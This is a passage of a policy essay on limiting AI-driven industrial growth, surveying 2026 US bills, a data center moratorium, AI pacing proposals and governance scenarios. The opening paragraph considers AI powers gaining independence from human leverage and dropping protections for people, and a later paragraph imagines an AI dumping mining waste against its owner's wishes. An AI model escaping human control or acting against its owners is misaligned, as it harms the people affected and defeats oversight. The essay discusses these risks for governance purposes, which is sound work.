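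People would be safer if they kept control of something the AI powers needed, such as chip factories or power plants that people could switch off. A treaty cannot create that leverage after people have lost it. The case that AI powers would keep a cap that protects people purely for the sake of their own stability is therefore weak, though they might keep it for a while if they had little to gain from changing it.

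### Proposals that could slow expansion now

No major proposal in the United States would cap waste heat or the total size of industry. The proposal closest to a limit on physical growth is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until new laws made AI products safe, shared the wealth from AI and gave communities the power to reject a data center.

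The bill would also require quarterly public reports on each data center's energy use, water use and heat output, which inspectors could check. A heat cap would need similar records for all of industry. But the bill does not cover mines, solar factories or robots, so it would leave most of an industrial explosion unregulated once companies had enough computing power to run it.

To discourage companies from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, much like the trade rule in the Montreal Protocol. The ban partly answers Binder's objection that some other country would always say yes, but only while other countries cannot make enough good chips themselves.

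Some House Democrats urged Congress to pass the national data center moratorium in November, after their party won control of both chambers, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The Trump administration favors building more data centers, so supporters might need enough votes to override a veto. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator, also wants a moratorium. His GRID Act, written with a Democratic colleague, would make data centers supply their own power. That could protect household bills, but it would not limit data centers' land use or the heat they release.

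The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is mainly about AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let a federal agency require companies to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing the most advanced models. If the agency counted computing power as an input, it could limit the data centers that companies use for training. The agency would have no clear authority over factories or solar fields that finished models helped to run.

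The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. This might cover an AI that dumped mining waste in a river against its owner's wishes. It would probably not cover a company that deliberately replaced a valley's farms with solar panels, and most displacement would come from such deliberate choices. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for an industry that doubled every year to almost triple, but officials could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost at once.

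Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants a different kind of speed limit. The principles for AI legislation that Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* include a waiting period before a new model can help improve the next, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. This could delay AI that can run factories, but it would not slow the factories once that AI arrived.

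Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has worked out what limiting the pace of AI would mean or how to enforce it. Physical growth is easier to define, because officials can measure terawatts and hectares more readily than a model's capabilities.

Of these plans, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* would regulate industry most extensively. The United States, China and other countries delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* explains that governments limit new robots as well as new computing power. They auction permits for both and share the proceeds with citizens. If the agreement collapses, they can disable or destroy the most important data centers before one side gains a decisive lead.

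*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which countries hold growth to a generous limit of one doubling a year. If energy use grew that fast from today's level, it would reach 510 terawatts in under five years, although economic output can grow faster than energy use. The planners put the chance that governments adopt something like this plan at 5 to 20 percent. To keep Earth livable, governments would also need to set a level at which energy use on Earth had to stop growing.
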